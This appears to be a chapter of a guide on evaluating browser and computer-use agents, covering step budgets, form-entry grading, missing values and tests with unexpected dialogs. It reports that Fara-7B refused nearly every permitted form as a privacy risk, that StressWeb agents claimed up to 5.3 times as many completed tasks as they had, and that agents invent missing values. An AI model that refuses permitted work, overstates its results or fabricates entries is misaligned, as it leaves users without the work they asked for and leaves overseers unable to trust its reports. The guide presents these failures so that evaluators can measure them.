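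*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies subgoal grading to whole desktops. The benchmark has 305 tasks, 2,814 subgoals and 67,264 human annotations. For each step in recorded runs, annotators marked which subgoal it was aimed at, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. The researchers then used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge new runs. The model matched the human verdict on 94.1% of subgoals, close to the 95.6% agreement between independent human reviewers, but it was much worse at judging whether a step had made progress.

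Claude Opus 5 completed every feasible subgoal in 75.7% of the OSWorld-Pro tasks, which the paper compares with 83.4% on OSWorld. The difference doesn't measure the effect of subgoal grading, because the OSWorld-Pro tasks are longer, use more applications and allow 250 turns instead of 100. The 83.4% also may not be Opus 5's score. The body of the paper attributes it to the "top Opus model", and it equals Opus 4.8's reported score on OSWorld-Verified. Opus 4.8 scored 77.7% on OSWorld-Pro, the highest of any model tested.

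In one run that completed all its subgoals, Opus 5 spent 59 consecutive steps on irrelevant actions, which a check of the final state would not reveal. Opus 5 gave up on impossible subgoals after an average of 9.5 steps, compared with 39.8 for Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 93.1% of feasible subgoals and Opus 5 completed 85.6%, but they finished similar shares of whole tasks (74.8% and 75.7%). Opus 5's missed subgoals must therefore have been concentrated in fewer tasks or in tasks with more subgoals.

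This detail takes a lot of work, as annotators spent between 5 and 20 hours on each task. It can also penalise a legitimate shortcut. Under the OSWorld-Pro judge instructions, each step can target only the current subgoal or the next one on the list. One task is to make a presentation that includes an agenda, a financial overview and recommendations, and its subgoals are to add the slides in that order. An agent that writes the recommendations first could produce the same presentation and still lose credit. An agent that opens a saved view of September's travel claims could also lose credit if the subgoals require it to set each filter.

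It seems best to pass or fail a navigation task on its final state and use subgoals to explain failures. When a run passes the final check without meeting every subgoal, a person should review it, because the agent may have found a better route or the check may have missed an error.

### Choosing a step budget

A tight step budget makes agents fail tasks they would have finished with more steps, and it affects some models much more than others, as the OSWorld 2.0 scores showed. In *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026), a 100-step limit stopped Gemini 3.8 Flash on 148 OSWorld tasks, GPT-5.4 on 29 per run and Claude Opus 5.5 on none, all with the same interface.

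The step limit can have a large effect on long tasks. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) sets 200 tasks on live websites. Claude Opus 4.6 met every requirement on 44.5% of them with a limit of 100 steps, and its completion rate was much higher with a limit of 200. It reached the 100-step limit on 39% of tasks, and in several of its worst runs it was still gathering information when the steps ran out. Qwen 3.5, a weaker model, gained little from the extra steps.

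More steps help only if the agent is still making progress. In the WebArena-Lite audit, reviewers could analyse 40 failed runs that had used all 25 steps. The highest progress in each run averaged 56.2%, and only eight runs reached 80%. A few more steps might have let some of those eight complete the task, but they probably wouldn't have helped an agent stuck in a scrolling loop.

A reasonable step budget is several times the number of steps a person takes. People averaged 7.9 steps on the WebArena tasks in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, while the two agents averaged 15.0 and 20.2, so a budget of twice the human average would cut off many ordinary runs. The 40 calls suggested earlier for the expense claim are nearly six times the seven steps in the example, which leaves room for wrong turns and a dialog. The evaluator should count steps in the harness's own units, since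 some agents batch their actions.

The evaluator then runs a pilot that includes the slowest agent in the comparison, raising the limit until few runs reach it and the success rate levels off. In *EpiBench* (2026), a test of research agents, raising the limit from 5 to 10 tool calls sharply reduced the failures caused by the limit and improved success. A further increase to 15 changed little, evidently because the remaining failures had other causes.

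One set of long runs can also be used to estimate results at smaller step budgets. *SceneActBench* (2026), which tests agents on 3D scenes, scored its runs at saved points as if the limit had been between 10 and 150 steps, and the ranking changed as the limit grew. These estimates are approximate because an agent told it has only 20 steps may work differently from one told it has 150.

Slow runs take time and money. A 100-step run of Opus 4.6 on *Odysseys* took about 30 minutes and cost $2.50. Jang and colleagues report the score per step separately, so a buyer can see that an agent is slow without counting its finished tasks as failures.

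## Testing form entry

The simplest way to keep navigation mistakes from affecting the form entry score is to start each run on the empty expense form, with the employee signed in. Before the run, the evaluator lists the value every field should hold afterwards, including the fields that should stay blank.

### What makes an entry correct

A form entry is correct if the right value is in the right field, in an accepted format, still there after submission, and supported by the instruction or the source documents. In the claim for the train to Leeds, the amount field should contain 46.80. An agent that enters 48.60 has the wrong value, and one that types 46.80 into a "Mileage" box has the wrong field. "£46.80" may fail because the portal accepts only digits and a decimal point. An entry can also be lost if the session ends before the portal saves it. If the form requires a reason for travel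 and the employee gave none, an agent that enters "client meeting" has made it up, even if it happens to be true.

Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, write the conditions on value and location as a rule for spreadsheet forms:

Correct(e, e*) = 1 if v matches v* and R = R*, and 0 otherwise

Here e is the agent's entry, v is its value and R is the cell or range that holds it. The asterisks mark the reference answer. The value can match loosely, since two ways of writing a date may mean the same day, but the location has to match exactly. In one example, an order form for business cards repeats a person's details in several sections and splits an account number across separate boxes, so an agent can find every value and still put some in the wrong place.

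*ParseBench-2* (2026), which tests how well software reads completed forms, treats a wrong value, a value tied to the wrong label, an invented value and a flipped checkbox as critical errors, and a typo as a minor one. For form entry, severity should depend on the field, because a typo is minor in a comment box but charges the wrong project when it is in a project code.

### How each type of field goes wrong

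| Field type | A typical error | What the grader should compare |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | Types into a box that already holds 0.00, giving 0.0046.80 | The stored text or number |
| Dropdown | Picks "Travel: air" instead of "Travel: rail" | The stored option |
| Date picker | Clicks 3 in a calendar that is showing October | The full date, with the year |
| Autocomplete or reference field | Types 2207 but never selects the project from the suggestions | The identifier of the linked record |
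| Checkbox | Clicks a box that was already ticked | The stored yes or no |
| File upload | Submits before the receipt finishes uploading | The attached file and its contents |
| Conditional field | Fills in the visible fields and misses one that appears later | Every field that the final answers require |

*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested web form controls one at a time, using 2,910 short tasks that covered 97 kinds of web component. A person needed 2.7 steps per task on average. Across six models and four ways of viewing and controlling the page, agents passed 86.3% of the tasks that involved choosing among fixed options, but only 71.2% of those that involved dates and times. On the date and time tasks, agents passed 83.4% with a tool that gave them access to the page's structure and 59.4% with only screenshots and coordinates.

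Many controls have an "Apply" or "OK" button that the agent has to press after choosing the right value. Guan and colleagues count a task as passed only after that step. In 8,864 failed runs by five models, they attributed 11.6% of failures to a missing confirmation and 19.9% to losing an open menu, an editor or a selection before the change took effect. They attributed only 3.6% to misunderstanding the value itself.

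Date pickers also vary a great deal, so one example is a poor test of an agent's skill with dates. *UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the automation company UiPath, includes 20 date-picker tasks. Some require a single day and others a range, and the calendar may open in a pop-up, accept typed dates or involve a time zone. The benchmark's 20 autocomplete tasks range from boxes that accept any text to boxes that accept only a listed item. An agent that types a value and moves on will succeed only with the first kind.

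An agent's success on the same task can depend on how a control is coded. In *Affora*, Gao (2026) built 60 interface components in plain HTML and in eight popular component libraries. A mid-tier model succeeded on 91% of the plain HTML tasks, but its score with the libraries ranged from 68.3% to 86.7%. One common cause was that the available choices appeared only after the agent interacted with the control. Evaluators should therefore name the library their test form uses and be careful about comparing scores from different portals.

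Some low scores mostly reflect the test's rules. In *FineState-Bench* (2026), models scored near zero on setting dates, times and dropdowns exactly, but the protocol allowed only one click. A closed dropdown usually needs one click to open it and another to choose an option, so the result is weak evidence about agents that can take more than one action.

Conditional fields are a problem for any agent that plans the whole form at the start. On the ServiceNow incident form in *WorkArena* (Drouin, Gasse and colleagues, 2024), setting the status to "Resolved" makes the "Resolution notes" field required. The agent has to look at the form again after each choice that could change it. A good test includes at least one such field and a choice that clears an earlier entry, so that the agent has to notice that a field it already filled is now empty.

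### Why the grader should read the stored record

In each of WorkArena's five form tasks, the agent creates a new record in ServiceNow by filling in between 1 and 26 fields. Some fields are autocomplete boxes or date pickers, and some are hidden behind tabs. After the agent submits the form, the grader queries the database for the entries the agent created and compares their values with the expected ones.

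The page on screen can differ from that record. An autocomplete box may show the name the agent typed while the stored record has no link to that person. A screenshot of one tab leaves out the values on the others. The site may also round a number, apply a default or reject the whole form when the agent submits it. The page can also be less clear than the record, since a date that looks ambiguous on screen may have only one meaning in the database.

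The grader also has to distinguish the new claim from the August draft. The safest way is to compare the database before and after the run. *LegacyWorld* (2026) does this for patient records in a dental program and accepts only the intended changes to rows and fields. WorkArena's check covers less, and Abrich found that it can pass a record with an extra field filled in.

### Three measures and what each hides

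Field accuracy is the share of expected fields that the agent filled in correctly. Whole-form accuracy is the share of forms with every field correct. Value accuracy after normalisation is the share of values that are correct once the grader has converted them to a common format, so that "46.8" and "£46.80" count as the same amount.

Field accuracy doesn't show how errors are spread across forms. An agent with 95% field accuracy on 20-field forms might make one mistake on every form, or complete 95% of the forms perfectly and get every field wrong on the rest. Field accuracy can also miss invented values. *FormGym* (Toles, Song and colleagues, 2025) excludes fields that should stay blank from its score, because an agent would otherwise earn credit for doing nothing. This is sensible, but the score then doesn't penalise an agent for filling in those fields, so the evaluator should count those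 errors separately.

Whole-form accuracy gives a form with one wrong digit the same score as an empty form. It also falls as forms get longer, which makes suites hard to compare. Normalisation keeps the grader from rejecting harmless differences in format, but it can hide errors that change what the website records. For example, if an agent enters 3 September as 03/09 on a claim form and the portal stores it as 9 March, a grader that reads the typed value as 3 September would still pass the form. Normalising the stored value instead of the typed one avoids this.

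Methods can rank in opposite orders on field accuracy and whole-form accuracy. In *CLAIRE*, Keerthana and Gupta (2026) tested several ways of filling in synthetic healthcare forms. A simple program that matched visible labels got 78.4% of fields right but only 15.0% of whole forms. Another, which matched the fields' hidden identifiers, got 70.5% of fields and 38.9% of whole forms right. This second program probably made most of its errors on the versions of the forms where the researchers had changed those identifiers.

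As with strict and partial scores, whole-form accuracy is the better measure of whether an agent can do the job, while field accuracy, broken down by field type, is more useful for finding what needs fixing.

### From one field to a whole form

If an agent gets each field right with probability p, and errors are independent, it completes a form of n fields correctly with probability pⁿ. At 99% accuracy per field, it gets about 82% of 20-field forms fully right (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82), and at 95% it gets about 36%. To get 95% of 20-field forms fully right, it would need about 99.7% accuracy per field.

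If errors in different fields aren't assumed to be independent, 99% field accuracy on 20-field forms is consistent with whole-form accuracy anywhere from 80% to 99%. The agent makes an average of 0.2 errors per form. Whole-form accuracy is 80% if no form has more than one error, and 99% if all the errors fall in 1% of the forms, with every field in those forms wrong. Assuming independence gives an estimate of 82%, near the bottom of this range.

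Errors often cluster because they have a common cause. An agent that opens the wrong receipt will get the date, amount and merchant wrong. One that confuses days and months may do so in every date field. Toles and colleagues point out that on a crowded page, entering a value in the wrong box can produce two errors, since it leaves the intended field empty and puts the wrong text in another.

Errors were strongly clustered in the results from Gu and colleagues. Their system got 59.68% of entries right on 200 spreadsheet forms averaging 27.5 entries each. If errors were independent, it would complete fewer than one in a million forms of that length without an error. It completed 15.5% of the forms. Some of the difference comes from short forms, but the errors must also have been concentrated in the harder forms.

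Errors can also be spread more evenly across forms than chance would suggest, if every form has the same difficulty. One method in Keerthana and Gupta's study, which filled in each form in a single pass, got 94.1% of fields and 51.8% of forms right. It also completed 51.8% of the conditional fields, so nearly all the forms it failed probably failed because it missed a field that appeared later. If each failed form had one wrong field, the forms averaged about eight fields, and independent errors would have left 61% of forms correct.

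Field accuracy may not show whether whole forms are improving. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) reports two audits of a voice agent that fills in forms during calls. In one, 0.117% of fields were wrong and 0.58% of calls had an error. In the other, more fields were wrong (0.17%) but fewer calls had an error (0.44%). The errors may have been more clustered in the second audit, or the forms may have been shorter. In either case, evaluators should measure whole-form accuracy directly rather than calculate it from field accuracy.

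### FormFactory and FormGym: results on older models

Two benchmarks first published in June 2025 are still common references for form filling, but their scores are weak evidence of how current agents perform. *FormFactory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 25 web forms in eight domains, including job applications, loans and insurance claims. It pairs them with 1,250 sources, such as CVs and written descriptions, that contain 13,800 answers in total. Each model received the source and a picture of the form, and had to produce all the clicks and typing for a page in one pass.

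On whole forms, none of the six models tested, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 1.1% for clicking the right place. Their scores for producing the right values ranged from 11.3% to 72.7%. GPT-4o, which often refused the task, scored lowest. But Li and colleagues counted a value as correct if it appeared anywhere in the model's output, even if it never reached the field. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, produced 99.7% of the dates correctly but clicked none of the date fields accurately.

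FormFactory therefore mostly measured whether a model could give exact pixel coordinates without seeing the effect of its clicks. Later models are much better at this. In ComponentBench, GPT-5.4 passed 83.8% of tasks using only screenshots and coordinates, although those tasks were shorter and the model could see the result of each action.

FormGym uses images of paper-style documents, which have no working web fields. The agent has to place text in the right part of the page, and the grader accepts an entry if its centre falls inside the field. The test set has 3,889 fields on 215 forms, including scans in several languages and car-loan applications averaging 88.6 fields per page.

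Models that placed text by coordinates generally scored 3% or less. Claude 4 averaged 4.5%, helped by a score of 21.0% on one set of forms. It often put text halfway across the page, and the fields in that set were wide enough that the text landed inside them. A computer-use version of Claude averaged 21.1% on a smaller sample, working in an online image editor with five minutes per page. Toles and colleagues built a tool that finds a field from its name, which raised Claude 4's average to 23.0%. These scores mainly measure how well a model finds blank spaces in a picture, and a form on a website gives an agent much more help.

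### Healthcare forms in 2026

*HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) tests form entry as part of longer office tasks. Its 135 tasks run on four simulated websites: a patient-record system, two insurers' portals and a fax service. In a typical hard task, the agent looks up a diagnosis and other details in the patient record, asks the insurer to authorise a treatment, then notes the result in the record.

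The benchmark has 1,698 checks. Programs inspect the state of the websites for 1,177 of them, and GPT-5.4 judges free-text notes for the other 521. An agent completes a task only if it passes every check for that task. The table gives the share of checks passed in three categories and the share of whole tasks completed. All the whole-task figures except the first are calculated from the paper's results for each type of task.

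| Agent | Filling in forms | Handling documents | Final actions, such as submitting | Whole tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's tools | 88.9% | 92.3% | 70.7% | 36.3% |
| GPT-5.4, OpenAI's tools | 84.9% | 94.3% | 66.2% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, common harness | 87.8% | 68.9% | 70.3% | 11.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, common harness | 23.4% | 49.3% | 40.5% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.4, common harness | 36.7% | 44.3% | 38.5% | 5.9% |

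The 36.3% covers more than form entry. Only about 47 of the 135 tasks include a form-filling check, and the rest depend on reading records, writing notes and deciding what to do about a claim. Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost as good at forms as the leading agent but completed a third as many tasks. Form scores also depended heavily on the harness. Opus 4.6 passed 88.9% of the form checks with Anthropic's tools and 23.4% without them, so the lower score can't be the model's limit.

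Bedi and colleagues read through Opus 4.6's runs and found that the agent often avoided downloading or uploading files, even though the harness allowed it. It also forgot details from earlier pages and often failed to record them in the harness's notes. When a form asked for something it hadn't looked up, it rarely went back to the patient record to find it, whereas a person would. A form test that puts every value in the instruction wouldn't reveal the forgetting or the failure to go back.

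The study also tested older models, and its simulated sites have no session timeouts or login codes. It describes well how form tasks fail, but newer agents would probably score higher.

### Reading the source, choosing the field and operating the control

A wrong value in the database doesn't show where the agent went wrong. The agent may have misread the receipt, chosen the wrong field, or chosen the right field but failed to set it. Testing the agent on several versions of the same form is one way to separate these errors.

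In the first version, the instruction gives every value beside the exact label of its field, so most remaining errors come from operating the controls. The second keeps the values in the instruction but changes the labels or their order. Keerthana and Gupta did this with synonyms and shuffled layouts. If the portal labels a field "Cost allocation" instead of "Project code", any fall in the score comes mainly from choosing the wrong fields. The third restores the original labels and moves the values into a receipt and an email, which tests reading. The differences between versions are approximate measures of each skill, because an agent that has to read several documents also has more to remember while it fills in the form.

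In FormGym, the accuracy of GPT-5 and Claude on car-loan forms fell by around half when the answers came in an image of another form instead of plain text. The forms to be filled in were the same, so the extra errors came from extracting the information from the image.

The trajectory can also help locate errors. *WebChallenger* (2026) describes an agent that receives a numbered list of the form's fields and must name the ones it will change before editing them. An evaluator could also ask for the intended values. If the agent writes "project code: 2207" and the stored code is blank, the problem arose at the form control or during saving. Writing this list may improve the agent's performance, so it is better to request it in separate diagnostic runs.

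Which errors are most common depends on the task and the model. Agents rarely misunderstood values in ComponentBench, where the instruction stated the target, but misreading the screen caused many of the failures in the newer office study by Artificial Analysis. For current agents, a form test that requires finding values in realistic documents is likely to be more informative than one that relies on difficult controls alone.

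### When a required value is missing

People often leave something out of their instructions, so a good test includes a required field whose value isn't in the instruction, the source documents or anywhere on the site. It gives the agent credit for asking for that value. Without such a field, testers can't tell an agent that checks its information from one that makes up whatever is missing.

A website won't reliably catch information that an agent has made up. Keerthana and Gupta give the example of a US healthcare provider's ten-digit identification number. An agent may reformat a number it has been given but must not create one, and a made-up number of the right length may pass a simple format check. The agent must not make up a reason for travel either, and that field accepts any text.

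*Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a form-filling example from the training data for Microsoft's small browser agents. The user asks the agent to submit a performance review of a colleague, Olga Petrova, with "Meets expectations" for everything except innovation, which is "Unacceptable". The agent enters the names and ratings, then reaches a required question about what Petrova could do better, which the user's instructions don't cover. It asks the user what comment to enter, types the reply word for word, and submits the form, as the user had already authorised.

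This example comes from 8,505 runs on 133 real forms, in which one copy of GPT-5.4 filled in the form and another played the user. The agent asked at least one question in 71% of the runs. On each page, it should enter everything the user has supplied and ask for whatever is still missing.

The expense claim could include a similar test. The form requires a reason for travel, which a simulated user knows but gives only if the agent asks. The reason should be hard to guess, such as "annual fire-warden refresher". If the stored record contains that phrase, the agent must have asked. If it contains "client meeting" instead, the agent invented a reason. An agent that stops and names the missing field has in effect asked, so the harness should send it the answer and let it continue.

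The test also needs forms with no missing information, or an agent could do well by asking about everything. The earlier Fara-7B model scored 0% on forms where the user had provided all the information and permission to submit, because it refused nearly every form as a privacy risk. A model trained on the new data completed roughly 80% of them. The evaluator should count unnecessary questions, such as asking for the amount when the user has already specified £46.80, separately from invented values.

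The original grader for Microsoft's WebTailBench penalised agents for stopping at a customer-details page, even when they could continue only by making up personal information. Awadallah and colleagues changed it so that stopping there counts as success. Their automated evaluations still had no simulated user. When a Fara-1.5 model asked a question, the harness sent a fixed reply telling it to continue without inventing anything, and the other agents had no tool for asking questions. This setup can test whether an agent stops before making something up, but testing whether it can get the missing value and finish the form requires a user who answers.

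## Testing recovery from unexpected dialogs

An unexpected dialog is a window, prompt or overlay that interrupts the agent's work and is not mentioned in the task instructions. Real portals open session warnings, surveys and cookie notices while people work, but a form test can run without any interruptions. To test how an agent handles an unexpected dialog, the evaluator runs the same task with and without it and compares the results.

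An agent has recovered from a dialog only if it resumes the task and finishes it correctly. In the claim for the train to Leeds, the session warning clears the project code. An agent that clicks "Stay signed in" and then submits the form has closed the dialog but filed a claim with no project code. *D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure by GPT-4o in an Android app. After the app crashed, the agent reopened it and returned to the search page, but pressed the search button without retyping its search term. Its action history still showed that it had typed the term, although the reopened page no longer contained it.

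### Where the dialog appears

| Type | Example during the expense claim | Where an agent can see it | How to create it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlay inside the page | A staff survey drawn over the form | DOM, accessibility tree and screenshots | Add it to the page's code |
| Native browser dialog | A plain box asking "Submit this claim?" | Outside the page; the automation software may close it first | Have the page call the browser's alert or confirm function |
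| Permission prompt | The browser asks whether the portal may use the camera | In the browser's own controls, outside the page | Have the page request the permission |
| Operating-system window | A notice that the computer needs to restart | Only in a screenshot of the whole desktop | Run a script on the desktop |

Which agents a dialog can test depends on whether it appears in the page or comes from the operating system. An agent that receives only the page's DOM and a picture of the page can't see an operating-system restart notice. The notice may not block the agent either, because automation software can send clicks straight to the page. A computer-use agent that moves the real mouse would have to deal with the notice before continuing. Operating-system windows therefore belong in tests of computer-use agents, and in-page overlays are the fairest choice for comparing browser agents that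 use different harnesses.

### Choosing the right response

The evaluator should decide before the run which responses are acceptable.

| Right response | Example | Evidence that the agent did it |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss | A staff survey | The survey is closed and unanswered, and the form is unchanged |
| Accept | "Your session will end in 60 seconds. Stay signed in?" | The session continues |
| Wait | "Uploading your receipt. Do not close this page." | No reload or further click before the upload ends |
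| Log in again | The session has expired | The agent signs in on the portal's own page and returns to the claim |
| Ask the user | The portal has sent a code to the employee's phone | The agent asks for the code and doesn't guess |
| Stop | The portal has locked the account and refers the employee to the finance department | The agent reports the lock and doesn't try another way in |

Some dialogs have more than one acceptable response. For example, either button on an ordinary cookie notice lets the agent continue, although a user might prefer the one that allows less tracking. Dialogs designed to deceive the agent or give it hostile instructions need separate safety tests.

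*PrecogUI* (2026) describes an agent for graphical interfaces that identifies the type of each system pop-up and picks the safest option, such as "Cancel", "Deny" or "Allow only while in use". It resumes the task only after the pop-up has visibly gone. This is sensible for permission requests and advertisements, but an agent that closed every unfamiliar dialog in the same way could lose the whole claim by dismissing the session warning.

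Chen and colleagues tested how much agents rely on closing dialogs. Many interruptions in D-GARA offered two buttons, such as "Install now" and "Close", and agents usually chose "Close". The researchers removed that button, so the agent had to install the update and find its way back to the task. Of the tasks that the small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B could do without an interruption, it completed 96.2% when it could close the dialog and 41.3% when it couldn't. For AgentCPM-GUI-8B, another small model, the share fell from 82.4% to 9.3%. A test in which every dialog has a working close button will therefore overstate how well agents recover.

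### Native dialogs that the model never sees

A web page can ask the browser to show a plain box with a message (an alert), a choice between OK and Cancel (a confirm), or a space for text (a prompt). The page stops until somebody answers. These boxes would otherwise freeze an automated run, so browser-automation software has rules for answering them and may do so before the model receives a new view of the page.

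Playwright, a widely used automation tool, dismisses these dialogs by default, according to Playwright's *Dialogs*. A developer can register a listener, code that runs when a dialog opens, to accept or dismiss it. If the listener does neither, the page freezes and the click that opened the dialog never finishes, according to Playwright's *class dialog*. A harness that uses a listener to show dialogs to the model must therefore also pass the model's answer back to the browser.

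WebDriver, a standard that lets programs control browsers, has a default setting for unexpected dialogs called "dismiss and notify". The setting appears in *user prompt.rs*, part of the code of Servo, an open-source browser engine. Firefox's code on Searchfox defines it as dismissing the dialog and returning an error that reports the dismissal. Selenium, a popular WebDriver tool, can accept or dismiss unexpected alerts, with or without a notification, according to its *Enum UnhandledPromptBehavior* documentation. The notification matters for an evaluation because the harness can show it to the model. If the harness drops the error, or the developer has chosen a setting without one, the model has no sign that a dialog opened.

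A harness that answers dialogs automatically can make a capable agent fail. Suppose the expense portal opens a confirm box that reads "Submit this claim?" and the harness dismisses it. Dismissing a confirm box is the same as clicking "Cancel", so the portal doesn't submit the claim. The agent sees the same completed form, clicks "Submit" again, and repeats this until it runs out of steps. A grader would record a failure to finish, although the model never had a chance to answer the dialog. If the harness accepts every dialog instead, the claim goes through, but the harness also accepts a box that reads "Delete this draft?" and so approves a deletion the model might have refused.

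Many sites show a "Leave this page?" warning when a person tries to leave a half-finished form. Mozilla's *Bug 1909822* quotes a WebDriver rule that the browser should skip this warning when the only active session uses the older version of the protocol. An agent in such a session can click a link and lose completed fields without seeing the warning a person would get. Comparing agents with people on this task would be unfair unless the evaluator restored the warning.

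Agent libraries such as Browser Use can add their own rules on top of these defaults, so the evaluator should test the complete harness. A page with one button that opens a confirm box is enough for this test. The evaluator runs the agent on the page and checks whether the model received the message, which answer reached the page, and whether the model or the harness chose that answer. If the harness chose it, the evaluator should leave native dialogs out of the model's score or report them as a test of the harness.

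### Building the disturbed run

The evaluator runs the same task without the dialog (the clean run) and with it (the disturbed run). In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) keep the instruction, starting state and success criterion the same in both. Each run begins with a fresh website, browser and conversation, so the agent can't learn from one run how to handle the other. For a disturbance to be fair, they also require that it be identical across runs with the same random seed, that the agent can detect it, and that a competent user can get past it in a limited number of extra actions.

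The dialog should appear at the same point in the task for every agent. A step number is a poor trigger, because an agent that sends five actions in one call might have filled in the whole form by the third step, while another has only opened it. D-GARA triggers an interruption when certain words are on the screen. For the expense claim, the session warning could open as soon as the third field receives a value. Some agents will fail before the dialog appears. Those runs still count as failures, but the evaluator should report how many there were, since the dialog can't have caused those failures.

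The tool that creates the dialog may itself affect the page. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) inserts faults by routing the agent's web traffic through a proxy, a program that sits between the browser and the website and can change what passes through. This requires no changes to the agent or the benchmark. With no faults inserted, the proxy didn't reduce success, though it added about 10% to the running time. Any dialog test could use the same control by loading the injection code with the dialog switched off.

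People should then attempt both versions using only the instruction the agent gets. Yin and colleagues did this for 140 of their tasks. On their first attempt, people completed 76.4% of the clean tasks and 66.4% of the disturbed ones. When they repeated the same task immediately, they completed 80.7% and 75.0%. The disturbances therefore made the tasks somewhat harder for people too, and only the part of an agent's drop in completion rate that exceeds the human drop suggests a weakness specific to agents. If people can't finish a disturbed task, the evaluator should repair it or drop it.

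### What to measure

Retention is the disturbed score divided by the clean score. An agent that completes 90% of forms without a dialog and 72% with one has a retention of 80%. This makes it easier to compare agents with different clean scores, but it can hide changes in which tasks they complete. Chen and colleagues therefore use a stricter measure, the robust success rate:

Robust success rate = tasks completed in both runs ÷ tasks completed in the clean run

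Retention and robust success rate can differ considerably. On D-GARA's 152 tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 80.3% without interruptions and 68.4% with them, so its retention was 85%, but its robust success rate was only 73.8%. These percentages correspond to 122 tasks completed without interruptions and 104 with them, of which 90 were the same. The agent lost 32 tasks that it had completed before, but gained 14 of the 30 that it had failed. The interruptions are unlikely to have helped with those 14, so chance differences between runs probably explain most of them, and probably some of the 32 losses. One clean run and one disturbed run per task are therefore too few to show which tasks a dialog affects. The evaluator needs several runs of each and a statistical test that accounts for the pairing of runs by task.

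Extra steps show how much work recovery adds. They should be counted only for pairs in which both runs succeeded, because an agent that gives up as soon as a dialog appears lowers the average. In the study by Yin and colleagues, people produced 27% more clicks, keystrokes and other browser events on their first attempt at disturbed tasks, but their median time rose by only 8%.

The evaluator should also save the form's values just before the dialog opens, just after it closes, and at submission. This shows whether the dialog cleared a field, whether the agent did so itself (for example, by reloading the page to get rid of an overlay), and whether the agent put the value back. Three runs of the expense claim show why the response and the entered data need separate checks:

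| Check | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button clicked | Close | Stay signed in | Stay signed in |
| Dialog gone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Right response | No, the session ended | Yes | Yes |
| Project code at submission | Nothing submitted | Blank | 2207 |
| Correct claim on file | No | No | Yes |

All three agents closed the dialog, but only Agent C recovered. A developer would need to improve Agent A's choice of button and make Agent B recheck the form after an interruption.

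### StressWeb: pop-ups and changed controls

StressWeb (Bai and colleagues, April 2026) has 149 tasks on ten simulated websites, including a shop, a calendar and an email service. Agents attempt each task under one clean condition and six disturbed ones. The pop-up condition opens windows with varying messages and buttons, which the agent must deal with before it can continue. The table shows averages across eight models. The checkpoint scores are partial scores.

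| Condition | Checkpoint score | Retention | Agents' steps | People's steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 54% | – | 62 | 7.0 |
| Cluttered page code | 50% | 93% | 64 | 7.0 |
| Distorted layout | 46% | 85% | 64 | 7.0 |
| Actions that sometimes fail | 46% | 86% | 67 | 10.3 |
| Pop-ups | 43% | 80% | 73 | 9.7 |
| Double click needed, with a notice | 31% | 58% | 87 | 7.8 |
| Double click needed, no notice | 26% | 49% | 91 | 7.7 |

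People met every checkpoint in all seven conditions. Pop-ups added fewer than three steps for them, compared with about eleven for the agents. The tasks were therefore still possible with pop-ups, although the people were computer science graduate students, who may figure out an odd window faster than most users.

Agents did much worse when some buttons needed a double click. This change is simpler than a pop-up, and in one version the page told the agent about it, but agents often repeated the single click. When the page didn't mention the change, 96% of the runs contained identical actions in a row, and one run had 92 of them. Agents in this version averaged 91 of the 100 steps allowed, so many runs must have ended because the steps ran out. These results suggest that dialog tests should include a window with an unfamiliar control, such as a button that works only after the agent has scrolled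 to the end of a notice.

Retention, the share of its clean score that an agent keeps when pop-ups appear, can favour a weak agent. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest retention of the eight models (90%) and GPT-5.2 had the lowest (72%). But Haiku's clean score was only 43.0%, and with pop-ups it still scored slightly below GPT-5.2 (38.5% against 39.8%). A buyer should therefore consider the score with pop-ups as well as retention.

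The agents were also poor at recognising their failures. In the worst case, they claimed to have completed 5.3 times as many tasks as they actually had. The gap was widest when the effect of a click had changed.

All eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, and none scored above 62% even on the clean tasks. The results are good evidence that these disturbances can distinguish agents from people, but they don't show how much current agents' scores would drop.

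### RealGUINoise: newer models and 42 disturbances

*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) tested newer models. The benchmark has 172 web tasks and 35 mobile tasks, with 42 types of disturbance. Some are dialogs or overlays, while others blur the page, delay its loading, shrink a close button or add a fake search bar. The study covered seven existing agents, five for desktop and web and two for phones. Six ran on GPT-5.5, and the seventh, Anthropic's desktop agent Claude Computer Use, ran on Claude Opus 4.8.

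Every agent succeeded less often, with relative losses of 13.8% to 42.9% for the five desktop and web agents. The table gives scores for two of these five and for both phone agents.

| Agent | Clean | Disturbed | Points lost | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Operating Computer (desktop) | 85.6% | 71.4% | 14.2 | 16.6% |
| WebVoyager (web) | 31.3% | 17.9% | 13.4 | 42.9% |
| Mobile-Agent-E (phone) | 40.0% | 25.7% | 14.3 | 35.8% |
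| AppAgent (phone) | 40.0% | 8.6% | 31.4 | 78.6% |

Of the desktop and web agents, WebVoyager lost the largest share of its score, mainly because its clean score was so low. It lost slightly fewer points than Self-Operating Computer. All four of these agents used GPT-5.5, so their differences come from the surrounding software and, for the phone agents, from different tasks. The two phone agents had the same model, tasks and clean score, but one kept three times as much of its success as the other when dialogs appeared.

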